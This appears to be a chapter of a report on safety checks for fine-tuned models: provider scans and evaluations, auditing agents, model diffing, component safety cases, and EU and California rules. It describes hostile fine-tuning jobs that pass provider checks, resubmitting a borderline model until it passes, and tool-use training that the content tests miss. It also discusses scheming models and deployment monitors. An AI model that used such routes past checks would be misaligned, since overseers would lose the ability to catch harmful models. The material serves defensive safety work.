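With a fine-tuning job, unlike a system prompt or a harness, the provider has the complete training file, the original model and the finished one before the insurer's model answers its first letter. It can also refuse to release the finished model.

### From upload to release

Providers first check the customer's account. OpenAI, which is closing its platform, accepts new jobs only from existing fine-tuning customers, and a provider can also ask for proof of identity. An eligible customer can still upload a harmful file, by accident or on purpose.

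Some providers scan the customer's training file before fine-tuning. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, in a version written for GPT-4o and GPT-4, describes an automatic check for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the check finds such content above a set severity, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories it found and doesn't charge for the job. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* requires at least 10 examples in a particular format but doesn't describe a scan of their content.

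A scan can flag data that an honest customer needs. The insurer's letters describe assaults, fatal accidents and suicides, and if the insurer had to remove such letters, the model would learn less about the claims that need the most care. Scanning can also miss harm, because a dataset as a whole can teach a model something that no single example reveals.

Providers can limit the training too, starting with which models and methods they offer. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) lists three further measures from earlier research: adding safety examples, removing problematic data, and steering the model's activations away from unwanted concepts during training. OpenAI's guide mentions none of these. OpenAI does let customers start from a model they have already fine-tuned, so small losses of safety could build up over several jobs. Fixed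 pass thresholds help limit this buildup because every new version has to meet the same standard.

OpenAI and Microsoft both test the finished model before the customer can use it:

| | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Content tested | 13 categories | Violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, self-harm |
| Method | Evaluates examples in each category | Simulates conversations with the model |
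| Pass thresholds | One for each category, set in advance | Set in advance, and customers can't change them |
| If the model fails | OpenAI blocks it and lists the failed categories | Microsoft blocks it, lists the failed categories and doesn't charge for training |
| Record | Results appear with the job | The service logs only "deployable" or "not deployable" |

Eight of OpenAI's 13 categories cover hate, self-harm, sexual content and sensitive data, with two for each. The other five are threatening harassment, violence, illicit acts, propaganda, and advice that breaks OpenAI's policies. Neither OpenAI's guide nor Microsoft's gives numerical thresholds, so a customer whose model passes can't tell how safe it had to be. Microsoft's log wouldn't show whether a model passed easily or only just.

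Chance can decide whether a model near the threshold passes. Suppose a provider tests 100 examples in a category and blocks the model if more than five answers are bad. A model that gives a bad answer 4% of the time would still be blocked about one time in five. A model that should be blocked can also pass by chance. If it has a 10% chance of passing each time, a customer who submits it five times has a 41% chance of getting it through. The provider should therefore take a customer's earlier failures into account, especially when failed jobs are free and the failure message identifies what to change.

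The test can also change. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini failed the checks, although an earlier model trained on the same data with the same settings had passed. The data consisted of questions about data analysis and plans for answering them, so harmful content seems an unlikely cause. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, which suggests a problem on OpenAI's side, but didn't explain what had gone wrong. A safety case that relies on a pass should record when the provider ran the test, since the same job might get a different result later.

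OpenAI also saves a usable copy of the model after each of the last three passes through the data. The guide describes testing the model that results from the job, but doesn't specify whether each saved copy is tested too. If only the final model is tested, a customer could use an earlier copy that nobody checked.

### Google, Amazon and Thinking Machines

Google leaves more of the testing to customers. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an automatic evaluation after training, but this is an optional preview feature that customers have to configure, and it is available in only one region. Google also screens what its models receive and produce. *Safety and content filters* describes some filters that customers can adjust and others that they can't. The filters block harmful output without changing the model's behaviour, so they stay in place after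 fine-tuning.

Amazon publishes little about its tests. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* warns customers that they may have to pay for a failed fine-tuning job if automated tests find answers that break the model developer's terms, but it gives no categories or thresholds for these tests. It also says that classifiers may check the later inputs and outputs of fine-tuned models. The version on AWS's European site doesn't mention fine-tuned models or failed jobs, so customers there can't tell from it whether the same tests apply.

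AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* advises customers to set up alerts for jailbreak prompts and sensitive information in training files. These alerts could help the insurer catch a claimant's bank details before training, but a hostile customer has no reason to set them up.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) make customers responsible for their datasets and give the company the right, "but not the obligation", to monitor how customers use the service. The clause on fine-tuning doesn't mention a test of the finished model. Customers can download the weights of some open models they have trained, and the company can't screen what those models produce elsewhere. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) sets conditions for using the company's own weights and modified versions of them, but it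 can't block a harmful answer. Customers on the free research tier can't fine-tune the company's own models. Microsoft's serverless service allows fine-tuning but not downloads of the result, so the modified model stays on machines where Microsoft can still screen its outputs.

### An agent that audits the whole job

Egler and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could catch hostile jobs that simpler checks miss. They trained eight hostile and five harmless models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and all eight hostile ones got past its existing checks. The researchers chose these attacks because they were hard to detect, so the result doesn't show what share of hostile jobs OpenAI catches.

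OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the hostile datasets, but it flagged 10.75% of a public dataset of helpful answers, including a harmless passage about death. An insurer could expect similar false alarms.

The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training file and query both the original and the fine-tuned model. In some setups it could also summarise the whole file, run code, or test a model with the 330 harmful instructions used by Qi and colleagues. It could adapt that test to what it found in the file. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

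Egler and colleagues ran 20 audits of each model with each set of tools, so each detection rate is based on 160 audits of hostile models and each false-positive rate on 100 audits of harmless ones.

| What the auditor could use | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection with no false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harm test only | 19.4% | 0.6% |
| Training file only | 23.1% | 18.1% |
| File and both models | 20.3% | 5.6% |
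| File, both models and an adapted harm test | 47.7% | 45.3% |
| The same, plus summaries of the file | 4.2% | 0% |
| All of these, plus running code | 56.2% | 6.2% |

The auditor did much better when it could use the training file to decide what to test. This is an advantage over using a fixed list of categories, where every job gets the same questions.

The best result, 56.2% detection, depends heavily on a single audit. The 1% false-positive rate represents one false alarm in 100 audits, which covered only five harmless models. Setting the threshold high enough to avoid that false alarm cuts detection to 6.2%. The low score in the second-to-last row probably has a similar cause, since giving the auditor summaries seems unlikely to have made it that much worse at recognising hostile jobs.

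Combining audits gave more stable results. Egler and colleagues had ten auditors examine each job using only the file and both models, then gave their reports to an eleventh auditor, which investigated further. This raised the detection rate at zero false positives from 5.6% to 49.4%.

Some false alarms were partly right, because the auditor had found that harmless training data had weakened a model's refusals. A control evaluation depends on what the model does, so the provider would want to know about this effect even if the customer meant no harm. Other alarms were less useful. The auditor gave high risk scores to a model trained on data about proteins and disease because it misclassified the data as false medical information. The insurer's letters about injuries could cause the same mistake.

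### Ten hostile jobs among 10,000

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs in a year and 10 of them are hostile. If the auditor with all its tools performs as it did in the study, it flags 5.6 hostile jobs on average and about 100 of the 9,990 honest ones:

**Hostile share of flagged jobs = 5.6 / (5.6 + 99.9) ≈ 5.3%**

Only about one flag in 19 would therefore be right, and four or five hostile jobs would get through. Lowering the threshold to catch more of them helps very little:

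| Audit | Hostile jobs flagged | Honest jobs flagged | Hostile share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| File and both models, 1% false positives | 2.0 | 100 | 2.0% |
| All tools, 1% false positives | 5.6 | 100 | 5.3% |
| All tools, 5% false positives | 6.0 | 500 | 1.2% |

Having a person review each flagged job makes more sense than blocking them all automatically, which would turn away about 100 honest customers to stop five or six hostile ones. At two hours per job, the reviews would take about 210 hours a year, which a large provider could easily manage.

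The true number of false alarms could be anywhere from about 3 to 540 honest jobs, since one false alarm in 100 audits is consistent with a rate of about 0.03% to 5.4%. That range is probably too narrow, because the sample included only five harmless models. The team of auditors raised no false alarms, but if that result also comes from 100 audits of harmless models, the true rate could be as high as 3%, or 300 jobs.

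A second automated audit of the flagged jobs would probably repeat some of the first audit's errors, such as mistaking medical data for misinformation. If the two audits' errors were independent, only one honest job would still be flagged, along with about three hostile ones. A different kind of check, or a person who can ask the customer about the data, would remove more of the false alarms.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. An audit using the file and both models cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. But that setup detected 20.3% of hostile audits at 1% false positives, and the larger set of tools costs more.

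### Comparing the model before and after

A provider can also look for changes inside the model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave the original and fine-tuned models 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in activations at the middle layer:

**δ = average(fine-tuned activations − original activations)**

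They then translated this difference into related words. When they scaled it up and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its training data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking wrote about cakes when asked for something unrelated.

An agent based on GPT-5 used these clues to work out what 33 models had learned, without access to the training data. It identified the broad purpose of 91% of them after sending at most five prompts to each pair of models. An agent without the clues identified only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

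The traces fade when the training data is more varied. When Minder and colleagues mixed the training text with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents generally failed to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. Broad training of the kind used for chat models left little or no trace. Providers who add general examples to protect a model's behaviour might therefore also make the changes from fine-tuning harder to interpret.

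The insurer's letters are all about claims, so they would probably leave a clear trace. But the provider already knows the subject from the training file. The comparison would be more useful if it revealed something the file didn't, such as a strong tendency to refuse payment when most of the letters approve it.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's outputs instead. For every possible next token, the method subtracts the original model's score from the fine-tuned model's score, then counts which tokens most often get the largest increases on ordinary text. If "excluded" and "declined" came near the top for the insurer's model, a reviewer would know to check for wrongful refusals.

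This method found more relevant words than Minder and colleagues' did, even when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as relevant text. On models with planted biases, it found words related to about a third of the biases, so an auditor would still have missed most of them.

Asking a language model to compare a model's answers before and after fine-tuning can work about as well as more complex methods. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), both this approach and one based on model internals identified a Qwen model that gave harmful advice. Neither detected that researchers had trained a Gemma model to assume its users were women, though both correctly reported that its answers had become shorter and less detailed. Both methods could also miss an insurer's model that treated some groups of claimants unfairly.

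Comparisons like these can produce long lists of differences, some of them due to chance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) adds statistical tests to identify the real differences, and its method recovered behaviours that researchers had planted. *CANARY* (2026) reports perfectly separating contaminated models from clean ones in tests on four architectures, with only 1% of the training data contaminated. Perfect results on selected examples are weak evidence of how a method would perform on thousands of customers' jobs.

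Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*) tested several methods for detecting hidden behaviours in versions of one small model. The best single method listed a word naming the behaviour among its top ten words in 11 of 12 settings, but no method withstood every deliberate attempt to evade it. The researchers also knew which word to look for, while a provider would have to recognise it in the list.

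They also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. By checking against these controls, the researchers found that two apparent detections were false. A provider could similarly compare the insurer's model with both the original model and harmless models trained on other insurers' letters.

### Agent conduct and monitor accuracy

OpenAI's 13 categories and Microsoft's four all concern harmful content. But OpenAI's guide says customers can also train a model to produce function calls, the requests it uses to operate tools. The insurer could train its model to approve claims this way. Because a payment request doesn't contain hate, violence or sexual material, the model could pass the checks in all 13 categories and still make false payments.

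The documents from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, AWS and Thinking Machines discussed here don't describe any routine test of how a fine-tuned model behaves as an agent, or mention measuring again how accurately a monitor scores its actions. These companies may do both privately, and other providers may publish more. Egler and colleagues' auditor did neither, because it questioned the models in single-turn chats and didn't give them tools.

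OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations of a fine-tuned model. The insurer could test how its model handles claims, but it couldn't measure the accuracy of a monitor that only the provider can run.

The provider could add both tests before release, while the model is still on the provider's machines. It could have the fine-tuned model complete several hundred tasks in a sandbox, with the tools the customer plans to use, and run the deployment monitor on every action. This would reveal some kinds of misconduct and show whether false alarms had increased. Red-team tests of the detection rate are more expensive, so the provider could run them only for jobs that train a model to use tools.

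## Approving custom deployments and passing safety claims to customers

After testing a fine-tuned model, a provider still has to tell the customer what the result covers and which conditions it depends on. Makers of other safety-critical parts have dealt with this problem for decades.

### Parts sold with conditions of use

Suppose a factory buys an electronic controller for a pressure valve. The supplier can promise that the controller will fail dangerously less than once in a million hours, provided that the temperature stays below 70°C and someone tests it every year. It can't promise that the factory will be safe, because it doesn't know what the valve will hold or who will maintain it. If the factory mounts the controller next to a furnace, the promise no longer applies, and the factory's engineers can tell because the supplier wrote down the temperature limit.

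Under IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, this information goes into a safety manual. ISO 26262, for road vehicles, lets a supplier develop a part before it knows which car the part will go into, as long as it records its assumptions of use. The carmaker then has to check that its car meets those assumptions. Under EN 50129, for railway signalling, the supplier passes on application conditions that the railway must observe. Barrett and colleagues, who cite all three standards, point out that developers of frontier AI don't currently provide anything similar.

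### A robot maker borrows a safety case

Barrett and colleagues tested what a customer can do without such conditions. RobotCorp, the fictional company with the $10 million harm limit, makes robots that work alongside people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. Four people spent 12 weeks playing the company's safety experts and decision-makers, and tried to build on the safety case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

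Google DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that this model didn't have both. It reasoned that if Google's oversight of its own staff stops all but the stealthiest employees from doing severe harm, it should also stop an AI system without exceptional stealth. This argument doesn't fully carry over to RobotCorp, because the model would lack the same abilities there but RobotCorp would be buying it without Google's reviewers.

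The team first inherited this assumption about oversight, then withdrew it because nobody could measure whether it was true. They replaced it with a claim RobotCorp could test: its checks would catch at least a stated share of harmful changes planted by an attacker as skilled at coding as the company's best reviewer, without too many false alarms.

The borrowed case was also vague about what it covered. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) couldn't tell whether "AI model" included a harness, memory and tools, how long the argument was meant to stay valid, or whether "internal deployment" meant all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. They still found the case unusually explicit compared with what most developers publish, and they could criticise it in such detail only because Google DeepMind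 had made it public.

RobotCorp kept the argument about missing abilities as one of three supports for its own case, but the team expects to remove it. The reviewers' list of objections may have been more useful. Four of the ten objections to the oversight argument no longer applied once the company stopped assuming that its reviewers could outsmart the agent. RobotCorp provided the other two supports for its case itself, by checking all code before it enters the product and by putting physical limits on the robot that software can't override. Google DeepMind couldn't have supplied the physical limits because it doesn't build the robots. For the insurer, the equivalent of those limits would be a cap on nightly payments that its bank enforces.

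The team set a target of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm over three months. It allotted half of that to harm involving human malice and a quarter to mistakes, which left 1 in 40,000 for scheming. It then allotted all of the scheming share to harm through the robots' software, leaving nothing for harm the agent might do directly to the company's finance or contract systems. The team acknowledges that this last split is unfinished and that it never derived the original target.

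They couldn't justify deployment, so they changed the decision to whether RobotCorp should keep paying to develop the controls and gather the evidence, nearly all of which was still missing. No agent wrote any code, and the trial mainly tested a method for showing that decision-makers understand a safety case. It is good evidence that this published case transfers badly, but weaker evidence of how a real manufacturer would fare with time, money and access to Google's engineers.

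### What a component safety case would contain

Barrett and colleagues want providers to supply component safety cases that customers could build into safety cases for their own systems. Each component case would state the conditions under which the provider's claim holds and describe the model's known failures. It would also include capability results, to help customers decide how strong an attacker to plan for, and the exact configuration that produced those results. Barrett and colleagues expect that arguing a model is safe because it lacks certain abilities will stop working for the most capable models, and they know of no component case that relies on alignment. That leaves customers to write control cases themselves.

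If the insurer's provider had supplied conditions of use, they might have looked like this:

| Condition | The insurer's claims assistant |
|---|---|
| The monitor receives the full result of every action | Not met, because a shell command can return just "done" |
| The provider has tested the monitor on any fine-tuned version | Not met until the provider does so |
| A blocked action ends the task | Met only if the harness doesn't retry |
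| The agent can't reach the internet | Not met, because the server is connected |
| A person approves every irreversible action | Not met for payments up to £2,000 |

The insurer's developers could have checked this list in an afternoon, before they installed the shell. A provider may hesitate to publish such a list, since a hostile customer could also use it to learn which conditions to break. The provider could share the details only with customers whose identity it has verified and keep the monitor's thresholds secret.

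European law already requires part of this. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider of a general-purpose model must give companies that build on it documentation of the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses and technical requirements for integration. Some open-source models are exempt. Under the EU's code of practice, such a company can also ask for further information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limits. Freshfields' *The final general purpose AI Code of Practice* gives 14 days as the normal deadline for an answer. If the insurer also sold policies in Ireland, it could ask which tools and permissions the provider had covered when testing its monitor. Neither summary mentions a duty to provide a tested bound like ε.

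### What providers check and what customers promise

Providers reserve some of their most capable models for selected customers. Anthropic offers the Mythos versions of Claude only to approved partners, and OpenAI limits access to its specialised cyber models. Approval lets a provider review a customer before granting access, but Anthropic's public policies for these models don't mention testing the partner's harness.

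For everyone else, the main instrument is a usage policy that sets out what customers may do with a model. Anthropic enforces its policy on all Fable traffic, including through other companies' clouds. For customers covered by its agreement on US health data, Anthropic also specifies which configurations can use these models. This rule comes closest to an application condition, though it protects patient records rather than limiting what an agent can do.

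| Arrangement | What the provider can check | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access | The customer, before granting access | How the customer builds and changes its harness |
| Usage policy | Requests and responses | Uses that look ordinary in the text |
| Fine-tuning terms | The training file and the finished model | The customer's stated purpose |
| Contract term requiring human approval | Any approval numbers in the conversation | That a person read the request before approving it |

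The last row is hypothetical for many customers. OpenAI, for example, only advises customers to keep human approval. A contract requiring it would at least give the provider grounds to cut off a customer that didn't comply. But if 1,000 customers signed the contract and 90% complied, 100 deployments would still lack a safeguard that the provider's safety case assumed. Every quarter, the provider could ask each customer for the records behind 20 randomly chosen approvals, which would expose a harness that approves everything automatically.

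Providers' promises about their own conduct can be just as hard to rely on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, adapted partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more in practice. But a customer can't cite an unwritten safeguard in its own safety case.

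### Who is responsible after a modification

Under the EU's AI Act, the company that first places a general-purpose model on the European market has duties as its provider. A customer that modifies the model can take on such duties too, but only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines. A rough test in the guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

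If the customer can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A customer above the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data. If the original model carried systemic risk, the customer must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the modified version.

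Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't come close. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. Fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters almost unchanged, so it cancels out:

**Share of original compute ≈ (fine-tuning tokens × passes) / original training tokens**

Suppose each of the insurer's 20,000 letters comes to 1,000 tokens with its reply, and the model trains on them three times. That makes 60 million tokens. If the provider trained the original model on 10 trillion tokens, the insurer's training is 0.0006% of that, about 55,000 times too small to meet the test. The insurer would need about 1.1 billion letters, which would take more than 5,000 years to receive at 4,000 a week.

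The result is similar with the fixed amount. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the insurer's job needs about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations for a model with 200 billion parameters. A third of 10²⁵ is about 46,000 times as much. Reinforcement fine-tuning uses more operations because the model writes many answers to each prompt. With 5,000 prompts, 16 answers of 5,000 tokens to each and three passes, the job would still be more than 2,000 times too small by the first test.

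The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its test, but expects more to meet it as customers use more compute. It chose the threshold partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. But the amount of compute doesn't reliably show whether a change matters for a control evaluation. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by fine-tuning it on 6,000 programming examples, and a new prompt or harness uses no training compute.

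Below the line, responsibility depends partly on who made the modification. The Commission wants to decide this case by case, and says that control of the weights may be an important factor when a customer fine-tunes through an API. On a hosted service the provider keeps the weights, so it could count as the modifier. The fine-tuned version would then be part of the original model's lifecycle, and the provider of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing that risk throughout the lifecycle. If the insurer downloaded an open-weight model and trained it, the insurer would probably be the modifier without having changed the model enough to become a provider. Apparently nobody would then have a model provider's duties for the changed version, though the insurer might have separate duties for the AI system it built. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle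 such questions.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) offers providers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter accept that they should evaluate a model throughout its lifecycle and continuously assess whether their safeguards work. The chapter applies to providers of models with systemic risk and doesn't apply to AI systems, so it doesn't require the insurer to retest its harness.

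California's SB 53 ties one duty more directly to modification. According to the National Law Review, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that later fine-tuning counts towards the 10²⁶. Read literally, the law might cover a customer that fine-tunes a model already above the threshold, but it is aimed at the largest AI companies. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also review their safety frameworks at least once a year, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) explains. They can be fined up to $1 million for breaking their own framework, though Stelling and colleagues find it unclear what counts as a violation.

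None of these rules clearly requires a new control evaluation when a customer gives an agent another tool, so the customer and the provider have to agree on whether one is needed.

### A change procedure for the insurer

RobotCorp's draft safety case usefully limits its claim to one combination of model version, harness and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may propose code but can't merge it into the product until the new combination passes its tests.

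The insurer could adopt the same rule for payments. Its record of the approved configuration should also include the adapter, the full text the model receives, the monitor and its threshold. Software outside the agent's reach would compare this record with the running system before each batch of letters. If anything differed without approval, the agent could still draft letters and suggest payments, but staff would have to release each one. Those manual checks would take about 33 staff hours a week, so the insurer has a reason to plan its changes.

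Some changes are safe enough to approve in advance, while others need a partial or full re-test:

| Change | Requirement |
|---|---|
| New phone number or duty manager's name in the system prompt | Pre-approved |
| Removing a tool, or lowering the £2,000 limit | Pre-approved, if monitoring and approval steps stay the same |
| Returning to the last tested configuration | Pre-approved |
| Rewording the model's instructions | Partial re-test |
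| New adapter trained by the same method on similar letters | Partial re-test |
| Changing how the harness summarises, retries or reports results | Partial re-test |
| Handling a new type of claim, such as travel insurance | Partial re-test |
| New base model | Full re-test |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning on database work | Full re-test |
| New tool that can pay, delete or run code | Full re-test |
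| Adding sub-agents or internet access | Full re-test |
| Moving to an interface that the provider doesn't monitor | Full re-test, with a replacement monitor |

Rewording a prompt needs a test because even ordinary lines, such as those about tone in Grok's prompt, can change a model's behaviour. Someone other than the developer who wants the change should decide which row applies, and choose the stricter one when in doubt.

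For a partial re-test, the insurer runs about 670 old letters through a copy of the system. At 15 actions per letter, this gives the 10,000 actions needed to check the monitor's false-positive rate and reset its threshold. Staff compare the model's decisions with those on file. A red team then makes 60 attempts, at ten minutes each, to cause the outcomes that the change is most likely to affect, which takes ten hours. If the chance of success per attempt has risen to 5%, the team has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once and so noticing the rise, but if it has risen to only 1%, that chance is 45%.

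A full re-test covers every outcome on the provider's and the insurer's lists, and includes the roughly 377 red-team attempts needed to measure the monitor's detection rate again. The provider also compares the model's capabilities with those of the attacker in the provider's original evaluation. The insurer can't run the provider's monitor on its own, so the contract should give the insurer access to a test environment where it can run the monitor.

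Several partial re-tests in a row could each miss a small decline. The insurer should therefore compare every new version with the last one that passed a full re-test, and repeat the full re-test once a year even if nothing seems to have changed. The contract should also require notice when the provider changes its monitor or plans to retire a model. Customers who fine-tuned GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 through OpenAI will need a full re-test after the January 2027 shutdown because they will have to switch to a new model.

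The agent shouldn't write the test reports or maintain the software that compares configurations. In RobotCorp's case, nothing the agent writes counts as evidence until someone has independently verified it. The insurer would need the same rule if its developers used a coding agent to build the tests.

Even a change that passes should handle only a small share of the work at first. In their review of Google DeepMind's safety case, Barrett and colleagues describe two updates that caused major damage without stealth or bad intent. In July 2024, a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The insurer could give a new configuration 5% of its letters for the first week,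 about 200, and hold the resulting payments for an extra day. If the new version paid or refused noticeably more claims than the old one did on similar letters, a manager could switch back at once, because switching back is already approved.
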